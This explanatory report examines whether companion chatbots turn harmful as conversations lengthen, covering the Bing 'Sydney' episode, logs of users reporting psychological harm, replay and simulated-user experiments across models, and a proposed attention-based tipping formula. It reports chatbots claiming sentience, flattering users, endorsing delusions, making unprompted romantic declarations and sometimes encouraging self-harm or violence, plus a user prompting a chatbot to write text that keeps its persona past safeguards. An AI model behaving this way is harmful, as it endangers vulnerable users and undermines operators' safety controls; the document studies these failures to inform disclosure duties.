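# Duties to disclose and warn when companion chatbots may turn harmful during a conversation

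## What are companion chatbots, and which of their thresholds are undisclosed?

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Some companies build products for this purpose. Replika offers an artificial friend or partner, and Character.AI offers many characters to talk to. General assistants such as ChatGPT can fill the same role for users who treat them as companions. Lawmakers disagree about which chatbots companion laws should cover. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that most of these US laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and keep up a relationship across conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover almost any chatbot that simulates human conversation.

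A companion chatbot can behave well for weeks and later produce replies that feed a delusion, deepen a user's dependence or encourage self-harm. The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025 after exchanging messages with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued its maker, OpenAI. The operator (the company that makes the chatbot available to users) rarely tells users when or why a chatbot's behavior might change in this way.

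How many people this concerns depends on what counts as companionship. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). A chart from the same February survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), shows that 4% of adults use them for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a figure of 27% of adults who use the internet, because it counts anyone who had recently used a chatbot for amusement, personal advice or role-play. Only a fifth of that group, or about 5% of online adults, had turned to one when lonely, which is close to Pew's 4%. The Elon group mostly used general assistants; 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months, and 8% had used Character.AI.

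*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. In November, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 33% of people aged 15 to 22 surveyed by Gallup in 16 countries had used AI as a companion.

### The Bing episode

The clearest early example of a chatbot changing partway through a conversation came from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In February 2023 Microsoft was testing a chat feature in Bing that ran on OpenAI's technology, and one of the testers was Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes his two-hour chat on the evening of 14 February, which began with small talk about the product's name and rules.

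Roose then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that holds hidden and dark desires, and asked the chatbot for an answer as unfiltered as possible. The replies turned to wanting freedom and power, and one mentioned engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. As far as Roose could tell, Microsoft's safety filter immediately replaced that message with a generic error, but the conversation continued. About an hour in, without any such request from Roose, the chatbot began producing declarations of love under the name Sydney (Microsoft's code name for it during development), along with claims that he did not love his wife. He tried several times to change the subject. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, he got sensible advice, and then the declarations resumed.

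Roose, a journalist, was deliberately pushing a product still in testing, as he admits, so this one conversation is poor evidence of how often such turns happen. Microsoft's reaction is more informative. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had produced those replies, but that the length and range of the conversation may have contributed. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or drift from "our designed tone". It offered two explanations, that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering and that the model tended to reflect the user's tone.

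Microsoft then capped sessions at five turns each, with a limit of 50 turns per day, as it announced in a second post also headed *The new Bing & Edge*. A turn was one user question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the product wiped the conversation and prompted the user to start a new topic. Only about 1% of conversations had run to 50 messages or more. Microsoft soon loosened the cap. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports that it reached 15 turns per session, the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble.

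Microsoft said it chose five turns because the vast majority of users had found their answer by then. That reason is specific to search and has little to do with when a model goes wrong, so the cap does not carry over to companion chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) collected the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The histories contained 391,562 messages, or roughly 20,000 per person. A five-turn cap would make companion chatbots nearly useless to people who use them this much.

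### How a model produces a reply

A language model generates a chatbot's replies. It is a program that calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next in a text. The program picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The text so far is called the context. It contains the operator's standing instructions, which users normally do not see, then the earlier conversation, then the newest message.

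A conversation does not change the model itself. The model also remembers nothing between turns, and the product sends it the whole transcript each time. So if its behaviour shifts at turn 200 and the operator has not quietly switched models, the shift comes from the context or from randomness in how the model picks words.

The context changes as a conversation grows. Suppose the operator's instructions run to 500 words, each user message to 100 and each reply to 200. On the first turn, the instructions make up five-sixths of the model's input. On the hundredth, they make up less than 2%, and about two-thirds of the input is the model's own earlier replies. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions special weight, so the instructions' share of the words doesn't measure their influence. But a model continues text in the manner of what came before, and by the hundredth turn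 it has a very long sample of one particular relationship to continue. Roose similarly suspected that his questions about dark fantasies may have created a context that made unhinged replies more likely. When he asked about rakes, the declarations of love were still in the transcript. If a conversation outgrows the model's maximum input, the product has to drop or summarise the oldest part, which may be where the user mentioned a diagnosis.

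Developers try to keep a model's behaviour steady through safety training. They give the model examples of good and bad replies, or score the replies it produces, and adjust its internal numbers to make good replies more likely. This doesn't guarantee a good reply every time. A trained model will very probably decline to describe suicide methods to someone who asks outright in a first message, but that doesn't show how likely it is to refuse after 300 affectionate messages, a situation the training examples may never have covered.

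A safety filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks messages or replies and scores them for risk. If the score is above some cut-off, the product deletes the reply, shows a helpline number or passes the conversation to a different model. Either the filter or the model can fail while the other works well. In Roose's case, the filter apparently caught the reply about viruses and nuclear codes but then let through an hour of romantic pressure on Roose, who was married, presumably because nobody had designed it to detect that.

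Persistent memory weakens the one remedy Microsoft could rely on, because a fresh chat no longer starts from nothing. Products with this feature store notes or excerpts from earlier conversations and insert them into the context of each new one. Users sometimes do the same by hand. One user whose logs Moore and colleagues studied asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot supplied one, and the user pasted it into conversation after conversation, refining it along the way.

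### Three kinds of threshold

A behavioural tipping point is the point in a conversation at which the model's output shifts from acceptable to harmful, and nobody chooses where it falls. In Roose's conversation with Bing it came about an hour in, or earlier if one counts the fantasies about viruses, and careful readers of the transcript could easily disagree about which message marks it. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, doubt that there is usually a single point. Writing mainly as psychiatrists, they argue that risk tends to build up over a long exchange, and that a person can deteriorate through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people even if the chatbot never gives an overtly unsafe reply. That seems right for many of the slow cases, where "tipping point" is a simplification. The term fits better where the output visibly changes,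 as Bing's did.

Users and operators have only partial knowledge of when a chatbot's behaviour will turn harmful. A user sees only one conversation, while it is still going on. An operator has transcripts from many users and can run tests, so it can learn in which lengths and kinds of conversation the chatbot's behaviour tends to get worse. OpenAI, for example, has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. But an operator can't identify the moment in a particular chat from these general patterns alone. Even a complete transcript leaves out the user's state of mind, and Morrin and colleagues point out that two users can write much the same words in very different states.

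An intervention threshold is the level of detected risk at which a product warns, refers, reroutes, alerts someone or stops. For example, a chatbot might show a suicide helpline whenever its filter scores a message above 8 out of 10. Someone has to choose that number, weighing false alarms against missed cases. Moore and colleagues faced the same choice in a study of past conversations. They had a language model read each message, along with the three before it, and score from 0 to 10 how well it matched each of 28 descriptions, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts. For most descriptions, they counted a score of seven or more as a match. For those concerning harm, they required at least nine, because they wanted few false positives and could accept missing some real cases. An operator afraid of missing a suicidal user has reason to set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

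The operator knows its own intervention thresholds or can look them up. Users mostly learn of a threshold by triggering it, and may not learn of it even then if they see only a generic error message.

A time trigger is a fixed period of use, such as three hours of continuous chat, after which a law or a product requires a reminder or a break. Bing's cap was a similar rule that counted turns instead of minutes, and it applied to everyone at the same point whatever they were talking about. Anyone can find out a time trigger by reading the statute or the product's notices. Its weakness is that it does not depend on what is happening in the conversation, so it will interrupt someone planning a holiday and may arrive two hours too late for someone in trouble.

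Any duty to disclose has to account for these differences. An operator could publish its intervention thresholds now. Because it can't know the tipping point of a future conversation, it can at most disclose what it has measured about where such points tend to fall, and it may have measured very little.

### What an operator could tell users

The least informative notice is a status disclosure, which tells users that they are talking to an AI. All 12 state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require one. It guards against the real risk that users mistake a chatbot for a person, but Roose had trouble sleeping after his conversation even though he knew he was talking to an AI. The chatbot's first reply had identified it as a chat mode of Bing, and he had tested half a dozen such systems and knew roughly how they worked.

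A risk warning goes further and names a harm: "Long use of this product may encourage false beliefs or dependence." The user then knows that something can go wrong, but not when, or how it would seem to them while it was happening. Some users have already noticed problems of this kind. In the Elon University survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 15% said it sometimes made them feel less in touch with reality.

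A threshold disclosure says when a chatbot's behaviour may turn harmful or when the operator will step in. An operator can only report tendencies in the model's behaviour, such as "replies become less reliable in very long conversations", but it can say exactly which topics trigger its own safety system, what happens next, and whether a human reads the messages. Users may be relying on the answers. One respondent in the Elon survey described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action", but whether the system would take action depends on a setting that only the operator can see. However, someone who wants to keep a safeguard from interfering, like the user with the pasted message, could use a precise disclosure to get around it.

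The most specific disclosure an operator can make is to tell a user that it has just intervened in their conversation and why. Microsoft handled the general part of this reasonably well with its cap, which came with a public explanation and a prompt to start again. It did worse with the deleted message, where Roose had to infer from a generic error that a filter had acted. How an operator interrupts a conversation may matter as much as how it explains the interruption. Morrin and colleagues compare an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult, and they cite research linking the premature end of therapy to poorer outcomes. They add that this does not prove any specific chatbot rule harmful. It does give operators a reason to test the wording of their notices on people before assuming that a sudden stop is the safe choice.

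## Do chatbots behave worse as a conversation goes on?

Some chatbots behave worse as a conversation goes on, some stay about the same, and a few become safer. Researchers have studied this by reading real conversations that ended badly and by running experiments that vary how much conversation a model is given before it replies. The real conversations leave little doubt that the harm can be serious, but they are poor evidence that the length of the conversation caused it. The experiments are better evidence about cause, though most of them use an invented user.

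Companion chatbots were giving harmful replies before the current worry about long conversations. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied posts from March 2017 to March 2023 on the largest Reddit forum for Replika users. The posts yielded 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 people, mostly taken from screenshots. The researchers judged that 29.3% of the excerpts contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot, including harassment, verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm and what they call relational transgressions, such as manipulation. Sometimes the chatbot started the harm, and sometimes it went along with something the user had begun.

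The 29.3% isn't the rate at which Replika misbehaved, because users chose which screenshots to post, and people tend to post what amused or alarmed them. Each excerpt also covers only a few exchanges, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot had behaved better earlier in the conversation.

### The logs of 19 people who reported harm

The fullest evidence about real cases comes from Moore and colleagues, who analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. They recruited participants through a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports such people. They excluded any log that showed no sign of delusion. Of the chats, 81% were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in 2026, and about 12% were with its successor, GPT-5. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

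Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored these messages against the team's 28 descriptions, or codes, and the researchers checked 560 of its decisions by hand. The model agreed with the human majority 78% of the time, and it mostly erred by finding matches that the humans didn't. Among 280 decisions on randomly drawn messages, it found 49 matches and the humans found 25, so the rates below are more likely to be too high than too low. The model was also much less reliable on some codes than on others. In the check, humans accepted 13 of the 14 messages it had flagged for a chatbot claiming sentience, but only 4 of the 13 it had flagged for a chatbot telling users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

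By the model's count, chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages, and did so at least once in 18 of the 19 logs. They attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. The paper says both that "more than 70%" and that "more than 80%" of chatbot messages were sycophantic, perhaps because one figure averages across participants. Both figures sound worse than they are because the category includes restating what the user just said, which a good listener also does. Those restatements made up 36.3% of chatbot messages.

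Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, which two researchers confirmed by hand. The chatbot acknowledged the person's pain in 66.2% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

Another 82 messages expressed violent thoughts about other people. The paper's results section gives 17% as the share of these cases in which the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence, but its introduction and chart both give a third. The chart also gives 16.7% as the share in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence, so the 17% is probably a slip for a third. Even that figure is uncertain, because the researchers confirmed the users' messages by hand but relied on the model to label the chatbot's. In the spot check, humans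 accepted only 3 of 10 messages that the model had flagged as facilitating violence, and 3 of 10 for self-harm. The true rates could be well below a third for violence and a tenth for self-harm, though they would still be alarming given what these users were saying.

### Does romance lengthen conversations, or the reverse?

In this study, after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Chatbot claims of sentience were also associated with longer conversations, though the effect was smaller.

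For each code, Moore and colleagues fitted this equation to the messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error

The ratio of interest, e^β₁, was above two for romantic messages. This result is weaker than it first sounds because the equation holds constant how far through the conversation a message falls. A message halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50 messages after it, and one halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500. Among messages at the same relative position, having more messages remaining just means being in a longer conversation. The regression therefore shows that romantic messages tend to occur in longer conversations, but it can't show that the romance came before the length.

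The link could therefore run either way. Affectionate replies may keep people talking, or a long conversation may weaken the effect of whatever training would have stopped the model from declaring love. The second possibility matters most here. Or neither may cause the other, since someone who wants a romantic partner will probably both ask for affection and stay for hours. The equation doesn't compare each user's romantic conversations with the same user's other ones, so a few very heavy users could account for much of the effect. One participant contributed 121,415 messages. Moore and colleagues say that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

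The evidence is somewhat better for what happens over a few messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. The order of events is clear here, but a conversation already deep in romantic role-play would produce the same pattern.

These numbers can't be used to estimate how common such harm is, because everyone in the sample had reported harm. The study also has no comparison group of people who had equally long and affectionate conversations without being harmed. This is partly why Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases.

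OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 900 million users, that would be over 600,000 people. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) quotes both figures but warns that the definitions are broad and that delusions are fairly common in the general population. Some of the users counted would have been ill without a chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on whether "AI psychosis" should count as a separate condition, uses only the term "AI-associated" psychosis because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause it.

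### Replaying the conversations to newer models

Unlike the logs, an experiment can give a model the same user message with more or less conversation before it. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this with real conversations in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 people in the same collection, choosing passages that clearly showed the behaviours they wanted to test. At each user message, they gave a newer model the real conversation so far and asked for the next reply. They scored that reply, discarded it and moved on to the next real message, so no model built on its own earlier answers.

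Every model the researchers tested, including GPT-4o, gave fewer delusional replies than the original chatbots had. The original replies, most of them from GPT-4o, were delusional in 86.2% of cases, compared with 50.3% when the researchers ran GPT-4o again. If you pick the worst passages from a set of logs, the same model will usually do better on a second attempt. The original product may also have added memories or hidden instructions that the replay lacked, in which case the test understates the problem. The rerun of GPT-4o is therefore a fairer benchmark for the newer models than the original replies are.

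| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (rerun) | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

Each column uses only excerpts chosen for that behaviour, so these are rates in unusually difficult conversations. The last column counts every reply in an excerpt, so a reply can count as a failure even if the transcript contains a warning from just before it. Failing to discourage self-harm is much less bad than encouraging it. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never encouraged it in this test, while Grok 4.20 did in 7% of replies.

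Newer or larger models weren't reliably safer. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, older model also made by Anthropic.

The researchers then tested length, using only GPT-5.4. They put up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and of romantic or companionable replies by about six, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four. Sycophancy and active help with harm didn't clearly change. These estimates allow for how often the same behaviour had appeared in the earlier replies, so the model wasn't merely repeating it.

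This is the most direct evidence that a fairly recent model behaves worse as a conversation gets longer. I would trust the finding that it gets worse more than the estimate of how much.

The 30.0% and 41.1% figures come from partly different excerpts, because excerpts from near the start of a conversation don't have 350 earlier messages and were left out of the longer condition. The self-harm excerpts came from only six people. The extra messages came from conversations that were already going wrong, and no one tested the effect of 350 harmless messages. GPT-5.4 behaved worse when given more of a harmful conversation, which is the situation a vulnerable user would be in, but length alone might have a much smaller effect.

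### Models that became safer

Nicholls and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that the effect of a long conversation history depends on the model. In September 2025, one of them played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn chat with GPT-5 Instant. Lee came to believe that the world is a computer simulation, while the chatbot took on a name and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then gave five models either none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by one of 12 test messages. In one message Lee proposed to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he wanted to cut off his family. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written which reply, scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours and four protective ones.

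GPT-4o got much worse as it was given more of the conversation history. Its average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. When Lee asked whether it was conscious, it said no with no history but called itself "an emergent mind" with the full history. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast had less room to get worse because it already scored 1.65 with no history, and its increase fell just short of statistical significance.

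Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant went the other way. Their risk scores averaged 0.26 and 0.12, and their replies became more protective as the history grew. They often drew on the relationship to do it, for example by taking responsibility for earlier replies so that the change of tone wouldn't feel like a betrayal. (GPT-5 had written those replies, but the models had no way to know that.)

Oddly, GPT-5.2 became safer with more history, while GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, became less safe. Differences between the two tests could explain this. A long history gives a model a pattern to continue, but also evidence about the user. Without the history, a remark about living in a simulation could be a joke or the start of a story, but 116 turns of Lee's decline rule that out. The excerpts in *DelusionEval* already included up to 20 messages showing trouble, so another 350 may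 have added little new evidence and much more of the pattern to continue. This is a guess, and nobody has tested both models on both sets of conversations.

Nicholls and colleagues also tested only one delusion and mostly collected one reply per model for each combination of message and history. They repeated two of these combinations five times and got largely the same answers, which is reassuring, but the repeats covered only a small part of the experiment.

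### A user who gets worse over 30 days

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) follows a conversation from the beginning, whereas both of these experiments joined one partway through. The researchers wrote 30 messages, one for each day, as if from a stressed, isolated and sleepless man who slides from odd experiences into psychosis and grows suspicious of technology, including the AI. They sent the same messages to 15 models. Four psychology students rated each reply from 1, for naively going along with him, to 4, for consistently treating his experiences as a mental health problem.

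Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 first raised a mental health explanation between days 3 and 6. GPT-5.1 Instant did so on day 7, GPT-4o on day 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on day 26. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. As the user became more ill over the month, those four models offered less factual discussion and more emotional support.

To describe how suddenly each model changed, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to its ratings:

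m(t) = 1 + (L − 1) / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₅₀)))

Here m(t) is the rating on day t, L is the level where it settles, t₅₀ is the day it is halfway to that level, and k is the steepness of the curve. For Claude Opus 4.1, k was about 10, so most of the curve's rise takes under half a day. The model went along with the man for 20 days and then changed its approach overnight. Claude Opus 3 didn't fit the curve at all, because it kept switching back and forth.

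In Roose's conversation with Bing, the output itself turned strange, but here a reply that would have been reasonable on day 2 was dangerous on day 25 because the user had changed. A test that measures only deterioration in the model's replies could miss this kind of failure.

Models that noticed the problem didn't always advise the man to stop. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated him as unwell from day 21, but never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot. The Claude 4.5 models suggested this on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. It is debatable whether that is better, since Sterna and colleagues count Haiku 4.5's reaction on day 3 as premature, and it resembles the abrupt withdrawal that Morrin and colleagues warned about. The study had only one conversation per model, and the man's messages were fixed in advance, so he could never take the advice.

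### When the simulated user answers back

Other researchers have a second AI model play the user, so that each message can respond to the chatbot's last reply. In the largest of these tests covered here, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations of up to 10 turns between nine chatbots and 30 kinds of simulated user. Each user combined a vulnerability, such as mania or depression, with an aim, such as getting permission for something risky. A third model scored the chatbot's replies for concerning behaviour.

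On average, the scores rose with the number of turns, and they rose fastest for users with mania or psychosis. But some conversations stayed safe throughout, some went wrong almost immediately and stayed that way, and in others the chatbot's behaviour got worse and then recovered.

Part of the rise comes from the test's design. The researchers told the simulated user to look for ways to make the chatbot fail, and the conversation ended once the chatbot failed, so the worst reply often came last. Many simulated tests have a similar problem. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early one, introduced the first delusional ideas at turns 4 to 6 and the grandiose ones at turns 7 to 9. A higher score at turn 9 therefore can't show whether the chatbot was responding to the length of the conversation or to the user's worsening state. The replay experiments avoid this problem by keeping the user's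 message the same.

The simulated user's personality also affects the results. Spiral-Bench, a public test by Samuel Paech, uses an excitable "seeker" who gradually starts ranting about delusional beliefs. Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on it, but did quite well with the different characters that Hua (2025) wrote for *AI Induced Psychosis*. A model that scores well on handling delusion can therefore still do badly with one type of person.

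Laban and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations and found that models also did worse at ordinary tasks over several turns than when they got the whole task at once. This makes some loss of reliability unsurprising, but it doesn't show that models become more likely to endorse delusions.

### Which models hold up, and for how long?

Grok has the worst record. Grok 4 had the highest score for concerning behaviour in the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest risk score in Lee's test, and Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions most often in the replay test. Grok is mostly unsafe from the start, so a warning about long conversations would not address most of the problem. The Gemini models do get worse during a conversation or react late. The Claude 4.5 models did best or nearly best in three of the four tests that included them. In the fourth, the replay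 test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 both endorsed delusions about ten times as often as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 did best in that test among the leading companies' main models, but it is also the one with direct evidence that it gets worse as conversations lengthen.

These rankings may not apply to the products people use. Most of these researchers sent their messages through an API, the connection software developers use, because it is cheap and easy to automate. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects the results by running 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half in the ChatGPT app and half through the API. Research assistants pasted a simulated user's messages into the app by hand.

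GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. GPT-5's behavior differed less between the two, and was somewhat worse in the app. In the app, both models recommended outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is clearly better for someone whose condition is getting worse, but it still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn.

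Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results with Spiral-Bench's August results for the same prompts and the same named version of GPT-5. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered protective ones by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. OpenAI had kept the same name for the model, so a user or regulator relying on the August result could not have known it was out of date. The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, and their makers have since released successors.

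## Can anyone predict when a conversation will turn harmful?

Nobody has yet shown that they can predict the message at which a particular companion conversation will turn harmful. The experiments described so far compare averages, such as GPT-4o's risk score with and without a long history. Predicting the turn in a single conversation would require a rule that uses the conversation so far to calculate how many acceptable replies remain.

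Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a rule for predicting when a conversation will turn harmful, and it is simple enough to check by hand. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) describes a broad class of AI failures as "foreseeable engineering risk". If the rule works, it matters to courts as well as to users, because a company that can foresee a harm will struggle to explain why it gave no warning.

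### Attention as a competition

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, or vector, which one can picture as an arrow. Texts with related meanings tend to get arrows that point in similar directions. To compare two arrows, the model computes their dot product by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. The dot product is large when both arrows are long and point the same way, and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions.

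Attention is the calculation that sets how much each earlier piece of text counts towards the next one. The model takes the dot product of the latest piece with every piece so far, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average their arrows. A real model repeats this in many parallel units, called attention heads, and through many layers. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, replace all of these with a single head and call the averaged arrow a compass needle.

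They also simplify the text by working with whole statements, sorted into groups, instead of single words. When a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the question belongs to the neutral group (A), "The Earth is round" to the acceptable group (B), and "The Earth is flat" to the undesirable group (D). Everything else is in C. Each group has one arrow, which is the average of the arrows for a handful of sample phrases. The next output comes from B or D, whichever has the larger dot product with the needle.

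Suppose the conversation contains only A, so the needle is A. If A·D is larger than A·B, the first output is D and the conversation tips immediately. If A·B is larger, the first output is B and the needle becomes a blend of A and B. Each further B makes the blend more like B.

The output can switch from B to D even as the needle points ever closer to B, because the dot product depends on length as well as direction. If D is a long arrow pointing roughly B's way, a needle consisting entirely of B can have a larger dot product with D than with B (B·D > B·B). At first, A's share of the blend keeps the output acceptable. Each new B dilutes that share, until the needle's dot product with D is the largest. The output then tends to stay at D, because the D statements now in the text pull the needle further towards D.

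The formula comes from adding up these pulls. Each earlier item P favours B over D by P·B − P·D, and attention multiplies this by e^(P·B/T), where T is a constant that sets how strongly attention concentrates on the closest matches. Each B that the model has since produced favours D by B·D − B·B, multiplied by e^(B·B/T). The tip comes when the second total overtakes the first. The number of acceptable outputs before that happens is

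n* = [sum over earlier items P of (P·B − P·D) × e^(P·B/T)] / [(B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number. If the top line is negative, n* is zero and the undesirable output comes immediately. If the top is positive and the bottom is negative, acceptable output can continue indefinitely.

### The formula by hand

Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with arrows of only two numbers each: A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). The conversation so far is A, C, C, A: a neutral item, other content twice, then another neutral item. They try two versions of C, one that leans towards D and one that leans away from it. They don't give a value of T for this example, so the figures below assume T = 1.

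| Earlier item | P·B | P·D | P·B − P·D | e^(P·B) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 1.377 | 0.151 |
| C = (0.2, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.28 | −0.12 | 1.174 | −0.141 |
| C = (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.16 | −0.28 | 0.12 | 0.852 | 0.102 |

For the bottom line, B·D is 0.72 and B·B is 0.64. The difference, 0.08, times e^0.64 gives 0.152.

With the first C, the two A's and two C's nearly cancel. The top line is 0.021, n* is 0.14 before rounding, and the output tips after one acceptable statement, as in the paper. With the second C, the top line is 0.507, n* is 3.3 before rounding, and the output tips after four. Without C, it tips after two. So what people have already said in a conversation can hasten or delay the tip, even when it has nothing to do with the question.

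The answers depend on T. GPT-2's design implies a T of 8, and with that value the same arrows give zero and six. The answers depend even more on the lengths of the arrows. The formula predicts a delayed tip only if B·D exceeds B·B, which requires D to be longer than B, and it isn't obvious why harmful statements should have longer arrows than harmless ones. Johnson and Huo measure the lengths instead of assuming them, and they report that the differences between B and D were typically ten to a hundred times smaller when they compared only directions.

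### Tests on models anyone can download

In their February tests, Johnson and Huo used six small models whose internals are public (two versions each of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT), with 124 million to 410 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They asked each model whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. For each question, they used six phrases to define B and six to define D. The formula correctly classified 16 of the 18 combinations of model and question as tipping at once or tipping later. Always guessing "at once" would have been right for 13.

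A lead of three cases in 18 could easily be luck. Even if the formula was right every time the two methods differed, chance would produce a split that uneven about a quarter of the time. The cases also aren't independent, because the same three questions recur in closely related models.

The scoring is a bigger problem. To make a prediction, Johnson and Huo let the model write one token (a word or part of a word). They predicted an immediate tip if the text so far had at least as large a dot product with D as with B. To find the actual outcome, they let the model write up to 300 tokens and looked for the first point at which the text so far met that same condition. For an immediate tip, the prediction and the outcome come from the same test on the same text, so the formula could hardly have missed one. If they scored the guessing rule in the same way, 13 of the 18 cases were immediate tips,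 which leaves five that tested the formula. It predicted three of those correctly.

They also ran a check that doesn't use the arrows. Claude, Anthropic's model, labelled 704 generated sentences as acceptable or not, and people who labelled them by hand agreed every time. The labels and the dot products agreed about undesirable output in 16 of the 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation. For example, "The Earth is not flat" has an arrow much like that of "The Earth is flat". This flaw would be serious in a companion chatbot, because a reply that talks someone out of suicide shares many words with one that encourages it.

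The undesirable label also covered sentences that were off-topic or nonsensical. GPT-2, a 2019 model with no safety training, often produces both. Straying from the subject of vaccines is quite different from telling a lonely user to stop taking medication.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added a 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia. The formula now classified 19 of 21 cases correctly, which implies that it got all three new cases right. They calculated that coin flips would do this well about once in 9,000 tries. But a useful formula has to beat always guessing "at once", which scored 72% in February.

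They also followed a question about the flat Earth through all 36 layers of the larger model, computing at each layer how far the question's arrow leaned towards D. The lean started close to zero, briefly pointed away from D, and ended at 405 times its early size. For a question about the capital of France, it grew only 25-fold. These multiples exaggerate the growth because they divide by a number near zero, but the pattern suggests that the lean towards a bad answer comes from the model's processing rather than the words of the question, so a company could not find it by screening the user's vocabulary.

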